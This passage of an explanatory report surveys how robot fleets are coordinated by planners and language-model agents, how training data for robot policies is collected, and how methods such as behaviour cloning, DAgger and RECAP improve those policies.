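Planners can avoid searching all of these. *Prioritised planning* puts the robots in order, and each one plans around the robots ahead of it. This is fast, but a bad order can leave a robot without any route, for example if a higher-priority robot parks at the mouth of a dead-end aisle while another is still inside. *Conflict-based search* starts by planning each route as if the other robots weren't there. If two robots would meet in the same place at step 7, it tries one version in which the first robot must avoid that place then and another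 in which the second must. Each version can contain a new conflict and split again, so 20 splits in a row could produce more than a million versions. Crowded floors have many conflicts, and *DEEPFLEET* (2025), a paper by Amazon's robotics researchers, notes that both methods struggle to scale when a dense floor needs plans in real time.

Routes that are sensible individually can also produce a *deadlock*. For example, four robots arranged in a small square can each be waiting to enter the spot that the next one occupies. None can move forward until one backs away, and other robots queue up behind them.

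Machine learning can help prevent such jams. MIT's *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* describes a system its researchers developed with Symbotic, a warehouse-robotics company. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning decides which robots should go first, based on where congestion is forming, and a conventional planning algorithm then gives the robots their instructions.

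A language model that takes seconds to answer would be too slow to direct robot traffic on a busy floor. It could still make less frequent decisions, such as closing an aisle after someone reports a spill, while the path planner works out each robot's detour.

### One agent for the whole team

In SPINE-HT, a single language model plans for all the robots. The operator describes the team and the mission in ordinary words, for example "There was a storm. Establish communications and survey for damage." The model turns this into a set of subtasks and marks which ones have to wait for others. A conventional program then checks each subtask against the robots' shared map. If a subtask requires close inspection of an object that no robot can reach, the program rejects it and returns the reason, and the model tries again. A solver assigns the subtasks that are ready to start to the robots. As the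 robots explore, they report new objects and failed subtasks, and the model revises its plan.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested the system on 16 missions in an office park that stayed in use. The teams had two to four robots, chosen from a small wheeled robot, a larger rugged one, a four-legged Spot and a high-flying drone. In a chemical-spill mission, the rugged robot and Spot searched in parallel, and once the team found the container, the small robot delivered a containment package. The system completed 14 of the 16 missions (87.5%), and 81% of its assignments were optimal. A human expert who wrote out every step and assignment completed all 16.

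SPINE-HT also ran 24 simulated missions of three kinds, succeeding in 100%, 75% and 100% of them, respectively. COHERENT, an earlier language-model planner with the same robot abilities available, succeeded in only 37.5%, 37.5% and 50%. It tended to produce long, repetitive lists of movements, and sometimes tried to query a robot about an image when the robot had no model for interpreting images.

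The researchers then reran six missions with parts of SPINE-HT removed. When the language model, rather than the solver, assigned the robots, all six missions still succeeded, but the share of optimal assignments fell from 90.2% to 80.0% because the model didn't account for travel distance. The solver seems to have reduced travel here without affecting whether the missions succeeded, but it may matter more in larger teams, which have many more possible bad assignments. Feedback mattered much more, since none of the six missions succeeded when the model received no information about what the robots had found.

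The failures show the limits of the checking program, which can check whether a robot is able to reach an object but not whether the subtasks would together accomplish what the operator wanted. In one failure, the program correctly rejected an impossible destination, but the model ran out of attempts before producing a feasible plan. In another, a robot had failed to complete a subtask, and the model misread the report and declared the mission a success.

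The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built a central agent called MAESTRO with Microsoft and demonstrated it at the laboratory's campus in Maryland. A researcher began with simple commands, such as having a ground robot take five steps forward, and worked up to "search this area and find a cold bag." To find the bag, MAESTRO had to identify which robot had a thermal camera, work out how far away it was, move it into position and use the camera to read the bag's temperature. APL says it has run similar but more complex tests outdoors with ground robots and drones. The Maryland demonstration shows that this kind of command can work, but APL calls it an initial proof of concept and gives no success rates. APL is also exploring military medicine. *Heads-Up, Hands-Off Medic-Robot Teaming with Foundation Models and Agentic AI* (Handelman, 2026) presents research in that area on pairing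 medics with robots, which the US Army Research Laboratory sponsored.

A central agent needs accurate information about what each robot can do, and the format of that information may matter. *A Hierarchical LLM-Based Framework for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Orchestration* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for maintaining power plants with a two-armed robot, a wheeled transporter and a small arm that fetches tools. A structured record for each room lists its equipment, connections to other rooms and rules, such as requiring two arms for work on an electrical panel. The language model uses these rules to choose a robot for each task, without a separate assignment solver.

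On 60 written commands, the best model produced a correct plan 91.7% of the time with the structured records and 85.0% of the time with the same facts in ordinary prose. On the 15 hardest commands, which required the model to infer several steps from a vague goal, the structured records raised the number of correct plans from 8 (53.3%) to 11 (73.3%). With so few commands, the size of this benefit is uncertain. In some of the remaining errors, the model kept sending a robot back to the same place.

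Lee and colleagues measured planning separately from physical work. In a mock-up of the plant, the transporter reached its position in 98% of trials, the small arm opened the right drawer in 92%, and the two-armed robot averaged 90% on three electrical-panel tasks. A whole job can still fail often when each part is fairly reliable. If planning and robot failures were independent, a job that needs a correct plan and all three robots would succeed about 74% of the time, or about 59% for the hardest kind of command.

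Central planning is convenient because one program has access to every robot's position and abilities, but a single misunderstanding can send the whole fleet to do the wrong thing.

### An agent for each robot

The work can instead be divided among several language-model agents. *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier systems in which the robots talk over several rounds until they agree on who does what. This suits robots that each know something the others don't, such as what their own cameras can see. But discussion is slow. If ten agents speak in turn and each takes five seconds, one round lasts 50 seconds. The agents can also agree on a poor assignment. In the earlier example, three agents could easily settle on the 18-minute plan because A is fastest at task 1.

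In the system that He and colleagues presented at the 2026 conference Robotics: Science and Systems, a planning agent splits an instruction into subtasks, works out which can run at the same time and assigns them to robots. Each robot has a manipulation agent, which turns its subtask into movements using tools that locate objects and propose grasps, and a verification agent, which compares images from before and after every movement. If there is a small problem, such as a slipped grasp, the verification agent has the same robot correct it, so the whole team doesn't have to replan. If an object is out of reach, the verification agent informs the planning agent, which can send a mobile robot to help.

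The researchers gave physical robots three tasks that needed teamwork, with 20 attempts each:

| Task | What the robots did | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Basket shelving | One robot put an object in a basket and another carried the basket to a shelf | 12 of 20 |
| Collaborative pouring | One robot brought a bowl to another, which poured water into it | 11 of 20 |
| Food preparation | One robot poured water into instant noodles while another put food on a plate, and a third then moved the plate | 10 of 20 |

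Across these tasks and three single-robot ones, the system failed 48 times in 120 attempts. About 60% of the failures came from choosing the wrong point on an object, such as the wrong part of a cup's handle. Better coordination or task assignment would not have prevented those failures. The study provides even less evidence about routing, since it used at most three robots and two of them were fixed to tables.

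The checkers probably helped. Over all six tasks, the system succeeded in 60% of attempts with them and 48% without, though the version without checkers had only 60 attempts, so the difference could be partly chance. Without checkers, the system succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at pouring and 3 of 10 at preparing food, but it succeeded in 7 of 10 at shelving the basket, a higher rate than with them.

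A task can still fail after a checker catches a problem. In a separate test of the shelving task, the researchers deliberately moved objects or put them beyond a fixed robot's reach. The system noticed 90% of the failures and always made a suitable new plan, and the robots carried out 89% of those recoveries. But only 40% of the attempts succeeded, because a robot that recovered from one problem still had to complete the remaining steps.

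The system also has no scheduler. It checks whether the earlier subtasks are complete before starting the next one, but it doesn't look for the fastest order, so a fast robot can spend a long time waiting for a slow one. He and colleagues list this as a limitation. The delays would matter in a warehouse, though not much in a kitchen with three robots.

Checking a plan before the robots move can also help. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Manipulation* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) describes two robot arms taking apart an electric-car battery, where some parts have to come off before others. Six language models each proposed a sequence, another model checked the order, and a conventional filter rejected any plan that mentioned an object that wasn't in the scene. Across 200 real scenes and 600 requests, the share of fully correct sequences rose modestly,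 from 76.1% with a single model to 82.4%, so about one in six still contained an error.

### Reaching a fleet through its manager

Sites with many robots often use fleet-management software to track them and assign tasks. An agent can call this software as a tool instead of directing each robot itself. Open-RMF is an open-source example that can coordinate robots from different manufacturers. *Nayantra*, by the developer shashank_br, presents a connector between Open-RMF and a language model.

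The developer's example command is "Send robot A to delivery point 3 and put robot B on standby." The language model receives a list of tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of describing software tools to language models. It turns the command into structured tool calls that name the robots, the destination and the requested state. The connector passes these calls to Open-RMF, which dispatches the tasks. On each robot, a navigation program called Nav2 then finds a path and drives the wheels. The language model doesn't control the wheels, so its delay matters only before the journey begins.

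The connector is part of the agent's harness, so the agent can do only what its tools allow. The tools also determine whether the agent or the fleet manager assigns the robots. The example command already names robot A, so there is no choice of robot to optimise. If someone asks only for a delivery to point 3, the agent could pick a robot or leave the choice to the fleet manager. The fleet manager is probably the better place for that decision, because it tracks every robot's location and current task. It can also reject a delivery point that doesn't exist, but it can't detect that an operator who asked for point 3 meant point 2.

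Nayantra is an early release. It works end to end in a test mode without robots, but its developer describes its connection to real robots as "functional but still maturing." The test mode can show whether a sentence produces the right request, but not what the agent will do when a robot reports a blocked corridor.

### A model trained on robot traffic

The language-model systems described here are research tests, demonstrations or early software, and the measured tests with physical robots used teams of at most four. Production fleets are much larger. Amazon announced its millionth robot in 2025, when it had robots at more than 300 sites. A central coordinator issues tasks on each warehouse floor, and conventional algorithms plan the robots' movements.

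Amazon announced a group of models called DeepFleet at the same time. They use some of the same neural-network methods as language models, but they learn from records of robots moving around warehouses. The models receive each robot's position, orientation and destination, and whether it is carrying anything. They learn to predict whether each robot will next drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. DeepFleet may be able to predict that a queue will form on the way to a loading bay, but it can't interpret an instruction such as "get the chilled medicines to bay 4".

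A trained model can estimate robot traffic more quickly than a simulation can. Amazon knows which algorithms its robots run, so in principle it could simulate the traffic. However, *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains that accurately simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power, because the fleet already uses all available computing time to improve its plans.

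The researchers compared four model designs on seven days of records from seven warehouse floors that they had kept out of the training data. Each model predicted the next 60 seconds of traffic. The best overall had 97 million parameters and used only data about each robot's surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. Even after the researchers adjusted for differences in timing, its predicted paths were 8.68 metres from the real ones on average, which is much too inaccurate for steering a robot through a crossing.

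The same model was much better at predicting congestion, which the researchers measured as the share of travel time that robots lose because other robots are in the way. If a trip takes 100 seconds but would take 80 if robots could pass through each other, the share is 20%. The model's error was 3.4% of the true value, so for a real share of 20% it might predict 19.3% or 20.7%. It could be useful for deciding when to send robots another way, even though it often gets an individual robot's position wrong. Another design treated the whole floor as an image, with each location as a pixel. Its congestion error was 187%, and the robots in its predictions jumped across the floor from one second to the next.

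In these predictions, the best model proposes an action for each robot, and a conventional program prevents collisions by reserving the locations that the robot will pass through. If one of them is already reserved for another robot, the robot waits. *DEEPFLEET* also found that larger models and more data improved the predictions, which favours a company with billions of hours of robot records.

It is less clear what DeepFleet does in Amazon's warehouses today. In the announcement, Amazon promised a 10% improvement in the fleet's travel time. In the later article, it claimed that DeepFleet could already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, making the fleet 10% more efficient. But the same article described congestion forecasts as the initial use and task assignment as a longer-term goal. On an undated page, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes the model as coordinating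 thousands of robots. Amazon doesn't explain in the announcement or the article how it arrived at the 10%, and the published experiments tested only predictions, so they don't show whether robots finish their work sooner when DeepFleet directs them.

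## How robot fleets collect training data

Amazon could train DeepFleet because its warehouse robots had already produced billions of hours of driving data. Engineers need data on robots picking things up, opening drawers or folding clothes to train policies for those tasks, but nobody has a comparable amount.

Training data was easier to get for language models than for robots, because people had already written most of it for other reasons. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 15 billion hours to read it all. According to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*, the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks, ABC-130K, has only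 3,500 hours. This comparison is very rough, because an hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of robot movement. The more basic difference is that somebody has to pay for nearly every hour of robot data.

### What one episode contains

At a data centre in Beijing, operators steer robot arms through washing fruit, according to FreshPlaza's *Chinese robotics data centre uses fruit washing tasks to train AI models*. A typical record of such an episode would contain:

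| Part of the record | In the fruit-washing example |
|---|---|
| Images | The sink, the apple and the gripper, from one or more cameras |
| Joint positions | The angles of the arm's six joints and the opening of the gripper |
| Actions | Where the operator moved the arm at each moment |
| Instruction | "Wash the apple and put it in the basket" |
| Outcome | Whether the apple ended up clean and in the basket |

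In imitation learning, the policy copies each recorded moment as a separate example, so even a short episode provides many. *Being-H0.5* (2026) describes about 14,000 hours of data from 30 types of robot, with roughly 1.5 billion frames, or about 30 a second. At that rate, a 20-second wash gives 600 frames. But they all show the same apple in the same sink, so the policy learns much less from them than it would from 600 different washes. The Beijing operators repeat the sequence 500 times to get 500 episodes.

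The recordings also need written instructions. Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) describes a state-funded centre in Wuhan where rows of employees watch the recordings and add a note such as "turn left" or "extend arm" every few seconds. Xiaomi automated this work for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a VLA, by using a vision-language model to describe how the gripper and the objects moved in each short clip. The model processed more than 100,000 hours of recordings in about two weeks. Automatically labelling whether an attempt succeeded is riskier, because a wrong label can put a failed attempt into the training data as a success.

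### Where the episodes come from

| Source | Main cost | Variety | Match to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot and an operator's full attention | Often low, with few rooms and tasks | Very close |
| Autonomous attempts | Robot time, resets and wear | Many places, but mostly simple movements | Very close, but with many failures |
| Interventions | A person watching for failures | Concentrated on what the policy does badly | Very close |
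| Deployment data | Low, once the robots do useful work | Many real situations, but few tasks | Very close |
| Wearable or hand-held recording | A person's time and a cheap device | Very high | Partial, because no robot is involved |
| Simulation | Computing, and building virtual scenes | High in layout, lower in physical detail | Depends on the simulator |

Teleoperation data fit the robot because the robot itself made the movements. The main drawback is that every hour of data takes an hour of a robot's time and at least an hour of a person's. Zhu, in *Data Pyramid and Data Flywheel for Robotic Foundation Models*, points out that the amount of data therefore grows only in proportion to the money and effort spent. Cheaper hardware helps somewhat. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) presents more than 3,500 hours of recordings, probably the ABC-130K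 collection, from two-armed stations that cost $8,000 each, compared with about $20,000 for the popular ALOHA design. Operators also usually can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work hard to demonstrate.

People can record themselves much more cheaply. Xiaomi used hand-held grippers with cameras, based on the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI) design. A person does the task with the gripper, so the recording shows a robot's gripper at work without a robot arm. Xiaomi described each movement as a change from the gripper's current position and angle, so "five centimetres forward" means the same thing whether a person or a robot arm is holding the gripper. The recording doesn't show whether a particular arm could reach that far, so Xiaomi trained its model further on about 10,000 hours of other data, including more than 7,200 hours from its own robots.

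Video of bare hands is even easier to collect but harder to use, because someone has to convert the movements of five fingers into those of a gripper. Video also doesn't capture the forces on each joint, the sense of touch or the limits of any particular robot's motors (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). NVIDIA's recordings include head and hand tracking, which makes the conversion easier but doesn't measure the forces.

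Human recordings have an advantage in speed as well as price. The robotics company Generalist, which trains its models mainly on data from wearable devices, argues that teleoperators move slowly because of delays, poor views and the missing sense of touch, whereas people using their own hands work at normal speed. Generalist claims that after this training, its GEN-1 model can learn some tasks to 99% reliability from about one hour of robot data each. If that holds outside the company's own tests, training will still require robot data, but much less of it.

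Simulation can multiply a few demonstrations into many. Zhu describes DexMimicGen, a program that turned five human demonstrations into 1,000. It cuts each demonstration into pieces tied to objects such as a mug. If the mug is further left in a new virtual scene, the program shifts the grasping movement left, joins the pieces back together and runs the result. The developers then used only the successful runs to train a policy for a real robot. In a separate test, adding 45,000 simulated demonstrations to 50 real ones raised a policy's success rate from 13.6% to 24.4%, though it still failed about three times out of four. *Being-H0.5* capped simulated data at 26% of its training mixture, because a policy trained on too much simulated data can do worse in the real world.

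Collecting data from interventions and deployment requires a policy that already works fairly well. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, described this to Understanding AI as a "chicken-and-egg problem" because robots need to be useful to collect data at work, but need data to become useful. One way to start is with a narrow job. In *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025), Grannen, Pan and colleagues had a robot photograph library shelves for two weeks and used the library's catalogue to filter the labels automatically. Teams can also combine data sources. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) describes a policy that learned first from teleoperation and hand-held recordings in homes, and then from live interventions.

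### AutoRT: language models that send robots out for data

Google DeepMind's AutoRT was an early attempt to ease the shortage by having language models direct a fleet's data collection. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, ran it on wheeled robots with one arm and a camera, in offices where people were working. Each episode went as follows:

1. The robot drove to a place with objects, using a map of things that a vision-language model had recognised in the building.
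2. A vision-language model described the scene in words and listed five objects, for example soap, a napkin, a snack, a cloth and a sponge.
3. The system chose how to control the robot: teleoperation, a short hand-written program for picking things up, or the RT-2 policy. It chose teleoperation less often when each person had more robots to supervise.
4. A language model proposed tasks to suit that choice. For the picking program it proposed three simple tasks ("pick sponge"), and for a teleoperator it proposed ten, with a request for "complex, creative, precise and dexterous motions."
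5. A language model checked each task against written rules. It either matched the task to a control method or rejected it and gave a reason.
6. The robot attempted one of the accepted tasks, chosen at random. The system scored how much the images differed from earlier ones, and the robot started again.

Google DeepMind called the written rules a Robot Constitution. The rules began with a version of the three laws in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Under this version, a robot must not injure a human, must protect itself unless that would break the first rule, and must obey people unless that would break either of the others. Asimov had put obedience above self-protection, but Ahn and colleagues swapped them because, at the time, people were more likely to endanger the robots by asking for unsuitable tasks. They also removed Asimov's ban on letting people come to harm through inaction, since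 the robots could do little to prevent harm.

More specific rules prohibited tasks that involved living things, sharp objects or electrical equipment, required lifting anything heavier than a book, or needed two arms. A last rule let a person steer the data collection with a request such as "collect gardening tasks". Of the proposed tasks, 61% were relevant with such requests, compared with 28% without them.

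In a sample of 64 scenes, the language model proposed 259 tasks, of which 31 were unsafe or impossible. The rule check caught 17 of these and missed 14, and it also rejected 28 acceptable tasks. All 14 missed tasks were meant for a teleoperator, who refused to do them, but an autonomous policy given the same tasks would have had no such safeguard.

The researchers also set up five scenes with hazards such as scissors, lifelike toy animals and people. When the language model had no rules, only 18% of its proposed tasks were acceptable. This rose to 70% when the rules were included in the proposal step, and to 83% when they were also included in the check. About one in six tasks that passed the check were still unacceptable, so the team also used conventional protections. The robots stopped if the force on a joint became too high, staff removed dangerous objects in advance, and a supervisor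 with a stop button kept the robots in sight.

AutoRT ran for seven months in four buildings, with more than 20 robots working at once at its busiest. It used 53 robots in total, according to Ahn and colleagues, or 52 according to Google DeepMind's *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024). One person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight that stayed in one place. The fleet recorded about 77,000 episodes with more than 6,650 different instructions:

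| Control method | Episodes | Success rate | Successes (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking program | 73,293 | 21% | 15,400 |
| Teleoperation | 3,060 | 82% | 2,500 |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% | 44 |

Most of the 77,000 episodes were therefore failed attempts by a simple program to pick something up. Teleoperators recorded only 4% of the episodes but 14% of the successes. RT-2 did so badly in unfamiliar offices that the team rarely used it. The language models could generate varied tasks in any room, but the robots lacked the skills for most of them.

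Ahn and colleagues judged the data mainly by their variety. The images were more varied than those in an earlier Google dataset, but their measure of variety ignored everything between the first and last image of an episode, so it shows little about how varied the movements were. To check whether the data were useful, the researchers added them to the training of an older policy, RT-1. Its successes rose from 0 to 3 out of 24 when picking from unfamiliar heights, and from 1 to 3 out of 10 when wiping. These numbers are too small to establish much.

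Later projects have kept the automatic task proposals but relied more on people to do the tasks. *AXIS* (2026) generates and checks new tasks automatically, and contributors demonstrate them by teleoperation through a web browser. A program checks each demonstration for success and filters out poor ones. The collection has 207 tasks and more than 50,000 recordings. AXIS's contributors don't need special hardware or to work at a central facility, whereas AutoRT had to keep staff in the same building as the robots.

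### How many usable hours a fleet produces

A fleet's daily output of training data is

$$\text{usable hours} = \text{robots} \times \text{hours} \times \text{share of time on task} \times \text{share kept}$$

Suppose 100 robots are each available for 16 hours a day. They spend half of that time attempting tasks and the rest on resets, charging and repairs. If engineers keep 40% of the recordings, the fleet produces 100 × 16 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 320 usable hours a day, a fifth of its 1,600 robot-hours. Either buying 50 more robots or keeping 60% of the recordings would raise this to 480 hours.

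The Wuhan centre has 46 robots and 70 trainers on eight-hour shifts, and its programme manager says it produces about 100 usable hours of data a day. If every robot runs for one shift, about 27% of the 368 robot-hours are usable. If the centre staggers the shifts so that all 70 trainers can operate a robot for their full eight hours, about 18% of the 560 robot-hours are usable. The 20% in the made-up example is therefore realistic, at least for teleoperation. Each usable hour in Wuhan takes about 5.6 hours of trainers' work, plus the time employees spend labelling the recordings.

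The number of operators is the main limit on teleoperation. Autonomous robots can work longer hours, but a smaller share of their episodes is kept. If AutoRT's engineers had kept only the successes, they would have discarded 77% of the episodes. Resets also take time away from the task, although AutoRT saved some of that time by having robots drive to a new scene instead of waiting for a person to tidy the old one. Luo and colleagues add that practice wears out grippers and shifts calibration, so a robot's hours can't increase indefinitely.

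Interventions produce few hours of data. If each of the 100 robots needs help once an hour and each correction lasts 30 seconds, 1,600 robot-hours contain only about 13 hours of corrections. These corrections may be more useful than ordinary demonstrations, but there will be fewer of them as the policy improves. The main limit on deployment data is the number of robots that have real jobs.

For wearable recording, people take the place of robots in the formula. Yang (2026), in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, reports that the data company Micro1 receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month from about 4,000 people, or roughly 40 hours each. The share of footage kept is often the limiting factor. The founder of another data company, Objectways, told Yang that only about half of the footage is usable. A simulator can run thousands of virtual robots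 day and night, so the formula gives an enormous number for simulation, but that number doesn't reflect how well the simulated hours match reality.

### The largest collections

The biggest data collections of 2025 and 2026 come from people using devices rather than from robots. In November 2025, Generalist claimed in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that it had 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding more than 10,000 a week. By April 2026, it claimed over half a million hours. The two totals are consistent with the weekly rate, but all three figures come from the company. Generalist referred to its "robot data operations" in 2025, but later said it had trained the base models without any robot data.

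State support matters more in China, where dozens of publicly funded centres have opened. The Wuhan centre cost 200 million yuan ($29 million), and the surrounding province announced a 10 billion yuan fund for humanoid robots. Zhang (2026), in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*, reports that the Beijing centre has more than 150 robots and says it has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data. The centre has also released over 300,000 recordings of two-armed robots under the name RoboMIND.

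| Collection | Hours | How people recorded it | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Human-1M | 1 million, with 100,000 released | Cameras and hand tracking on people | Company claim, relayed by O’Shei |
| Generalist, GEN-1 | Over 500,000 | Wearable devices on people | Company claim |
| Xiaomi, first training stage | Over 100,000 | Hand-held grippers | Company claim |
| Beijing humanoid centre | Nearly 30,000 | Robots in staged rooms | The centre's claim |
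| *Being-H0.5* | About 14,000 | 30 types of robot, some simulated | Pooled from existing datasets |
| Xiaomi's own robots | Over 7,200 | Two-armed and mobile robots | Company claim |
| *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* | Over 3,500 | Teleoperated two-armed robots | Open dataset |
| AgiBot World | About 3,000 | Two-armed robots | Open dataset |

The rows overlap because the *Being-H0.5* pool includes AgiBot World. Outsiders can download an open dataset and count its hours, but they can't do this for Generalist's collection or the 900,000 hours that NVIDIA has kept private. Tesla has also explored using videos of people to train its Optimus humanoid.

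An hour also means very different things across these totals. At 100 usable hours a day, the Wuhan centre would need almost 14 years to match Generalist's half a million hours, but its hours come from real robots. Generalist found that the quality and variety of its data mattered more than the amount. Micro1's head of robotics data told Yang that the field needs "probably billions of hours", but Micro1 sells such data. Nobody has established how much a general-purpose robot would need.

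### Recording homes and workplaces

The most varied data come from homes and workplaces, where privacy is hard to protect. Micro1's contributors in 71 countries film their chores with phones strapped to their heads. Generalist has recorded in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. According to Understanding AI, the startup Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free if it could film the work through cameras in the cleaners' caps, and planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies. The company 1X wants to put humanoid robots in people's homes and have remote operators control them part of the time.

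A contributor who films their own kitchen can't consent on behalf of a flatmate or visitor who walks past. The camera may also pick up letters, medicine labels and computer screens. Employees may not feel free to refuse a camera that their employer wants, particularly if the recordings could help train a robot to do the same job.

Contributors may also not realise how many people will see a recording. Companies often pay staff to label it, and those that sell data pass it on to customers. A remote operator sees the inside of a home live. If someone withdraws consent, the company can delete the file, but a model already trained on it keeps what it learned unless the company retrains it without the recording.

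Blurring faces and removing sound before a recording leaves the device would help protect privacy. It would probably do little harm to training, because a policy for washing up mainly needs images of the hands and the dishes. Blurring objects is less suitable, since a robot that sorts post or fetches medicine has to learn from images of them. Recording in the staged kitchens and bedrooms in Wuhan avoids filming anyone's home, but a policy trained only on those recordings will learn from far fewer kinds of kitchen.

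## How collected experience improves robot policies and other models

A stored recording has no effect on a robot's behaviour until engineers train a model on it. For a fleet that folds cardboard boxes, one round of improvement might go like this:

1. Engineers filter the stored episodes and discard those with a blocked camera or missing joint readings.
2. A person or a program labels each remaining episode as a success or a failure and marks the parts where a person took over.
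3. Engineers train a new version of the policy, usually on a mixture of new and old episodes.
4. They test it against the current version, ideally on robots that supplied none of the training data.
5. If the new version is better, they release it to the fleet.
6. The robots go back to folding boxes and record new episodes, including mistakes that the old policy never made.

The steps can also overlap. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a fleet of up to 96 robots keeps working while a training program updates the robots' shared policy, so two robots may run different versions at the same time.

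### Copying recorded movements

The simplest form of the training step is *behaviour cloning*, the standard method of imitation learning. Let $o$ be what the robot senses at one moment, $\ell$ the written instruction and $a$ the recorded movement. The policy $\pi_\theta$ gives every possible movement a probability, which depends on the network's adjustable numbers $\theta$. Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the recorded movements as probable as possible:

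$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell,a)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of recordings and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. If the policy gives the recorded movement a probability of 0.5, that moment adds 0.69 to the sum being averaged. If the probability is 0.01, the moment adds 4.6, so the moments where the policy disagrees strongly with the recording have the most influence on training.

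The formula does not account for how good the movement was. This is acceptable for careful demonstrations but not for a robot's own attempts. *π∗0.6* (2025), an article by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, points out that a policy trained to copy its own episodes learns to repeat its mistakes. Engineers can remove the failed episodes before training, which is called *filtered* behaviour cloning. But this can keep a clumsy grasp that the robot happened to recover from, and discard a minute of good work that came before a mistake.

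### Corrections where the robot goes wrong

Demonstrations mostly show situations that a skilled person gets into, while a policy's mistakes take it into other ones. A method called DAgger collects training examples in those other situations. If $\pi_k$ is the policy after $k$ rounds and $a^{*}(o)$ is what an expert would do in situation $o$, each round enlarges the dataset as follows:

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{(o,\, a^{*}(o)) : o \text{ is a situation that } \pi_k \text{ reached}\}$$

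Engineers then run behaviour cloning on the larger set, which pairs situations from the policy with movements from the expert. Asking an expert for the right movement at every moment would be very slow, so robotics teams often rely on interventions instead.

Interventions have limits even when the operator is skilled. Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence note that taking over disrupts the task, that experts don't always correct equally well, and that corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. An operator can easily see that the robot has dropped a box, but probably won't notice that it could have made a fold two seconds faster.

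### RECAP: learning from successes and failures

An outcome label such as "failed" applies to the whole episode, even though most of the movements in a failed episode may have been fine. In an example from Physical Intelligence's article, a robot making espresso picks up the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the ground coffee) at the wrong angle and, much later, can't fit it into the machine because of that grasp.

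RECAP is Physical Intelligence's method for finding the movements that mattered. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in the research paper *π∗0.6*, give every step of an episode a reward of −1. The last step gets 0 if the episode succeeded and a large penalty if it failed. A value function $V$ learns to predict the total reward from any situation to the end of the episode, so in an episode that is going well it estimates how many steps remain. The *advantage* of a movement compares the situation before it with the situation $N$ steps later:

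$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k \;+\; V(o_{t+N}) \;-\; V(o_t)$$

Suppose the espresso robot has about 3,000 steps to go, which is a minute at the robot's 50 steps a second, so $V(o_t) = -3{,}000$. One second later, after a good grasp, the value function predicts −2,900. The advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, because the robot used 50 steps to make 100 steps' worth of progress. If the robot takes the basket at a bad angle, the value function might predict −3,400, since earlier episodes with such a grasp took longer or failed. The advantage is then −450, and the method has located the mistake before the insertion goes wrong. (The real system rescales these numbers to lie between −1 and 0.)

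The method then turns the advantage into a yes-or-no label $I$, which is "positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. The policy trains on all the episodes, good and bad, with the label as an extra piece of text in its input:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell) \;-\; \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a \mid I, o, \ell)\right]$$

Both terms are behaviour cloning, the first without the label and the second with it, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. In practice, the researchers randomly leave the label out of some training examples instead of adjusting $\alpha$. The policy learns what good and bad movements look like in each situation, and when the robot runs, its input always includes the words "Advantage: positive". The value function isn't needed then, so the robot reacts as quickly as before. Movements a person makes during an intervention always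 get the positive label, which assumes that the person chose good movements.

Researchers first trained the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. For each task, they trained it further on demonstrations, then ran it on stations with two arms and three cameras. People judged every episode and sometimes took over. A round of retraining took about 200 hours on average on a single high-end graphics processor, ranging from 20 to 520 hours.

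| Task | What counted as success | Change compared with training on the task's demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Folded and stacked within 200 seconds | Success was already close to the maximum; successes per hour rose by about 50% |
| Varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | Folded and stacked within 500 seconds | Successes per hour more than doubled and failures roughly halved |
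| Double espresso | Served within 200 seconds with no spill or dropped portafilter | Successes per hour more than doubled and failures roughly halved |
| Cardboard boxes | Folded, labelled and stacked within 600 seconds | Successes per hour fell after the first round and about doubled in the second |

The final policies succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. The comparison policy's initial training already included the advantage labels, so the gain over a policy trained only to imitate people was even larger. In a separate test, the robot kept folding a T-shirt incorrectly, with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

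The company's article claims that the success rate for espresso more than doubled, while the paper reports only that failures roughly halved. A success rate that more than doubled to above 90% must have started below 50%, so failures would have fallen to less than a fifth of their earlier level. The paper's more modest claim is safer to use.

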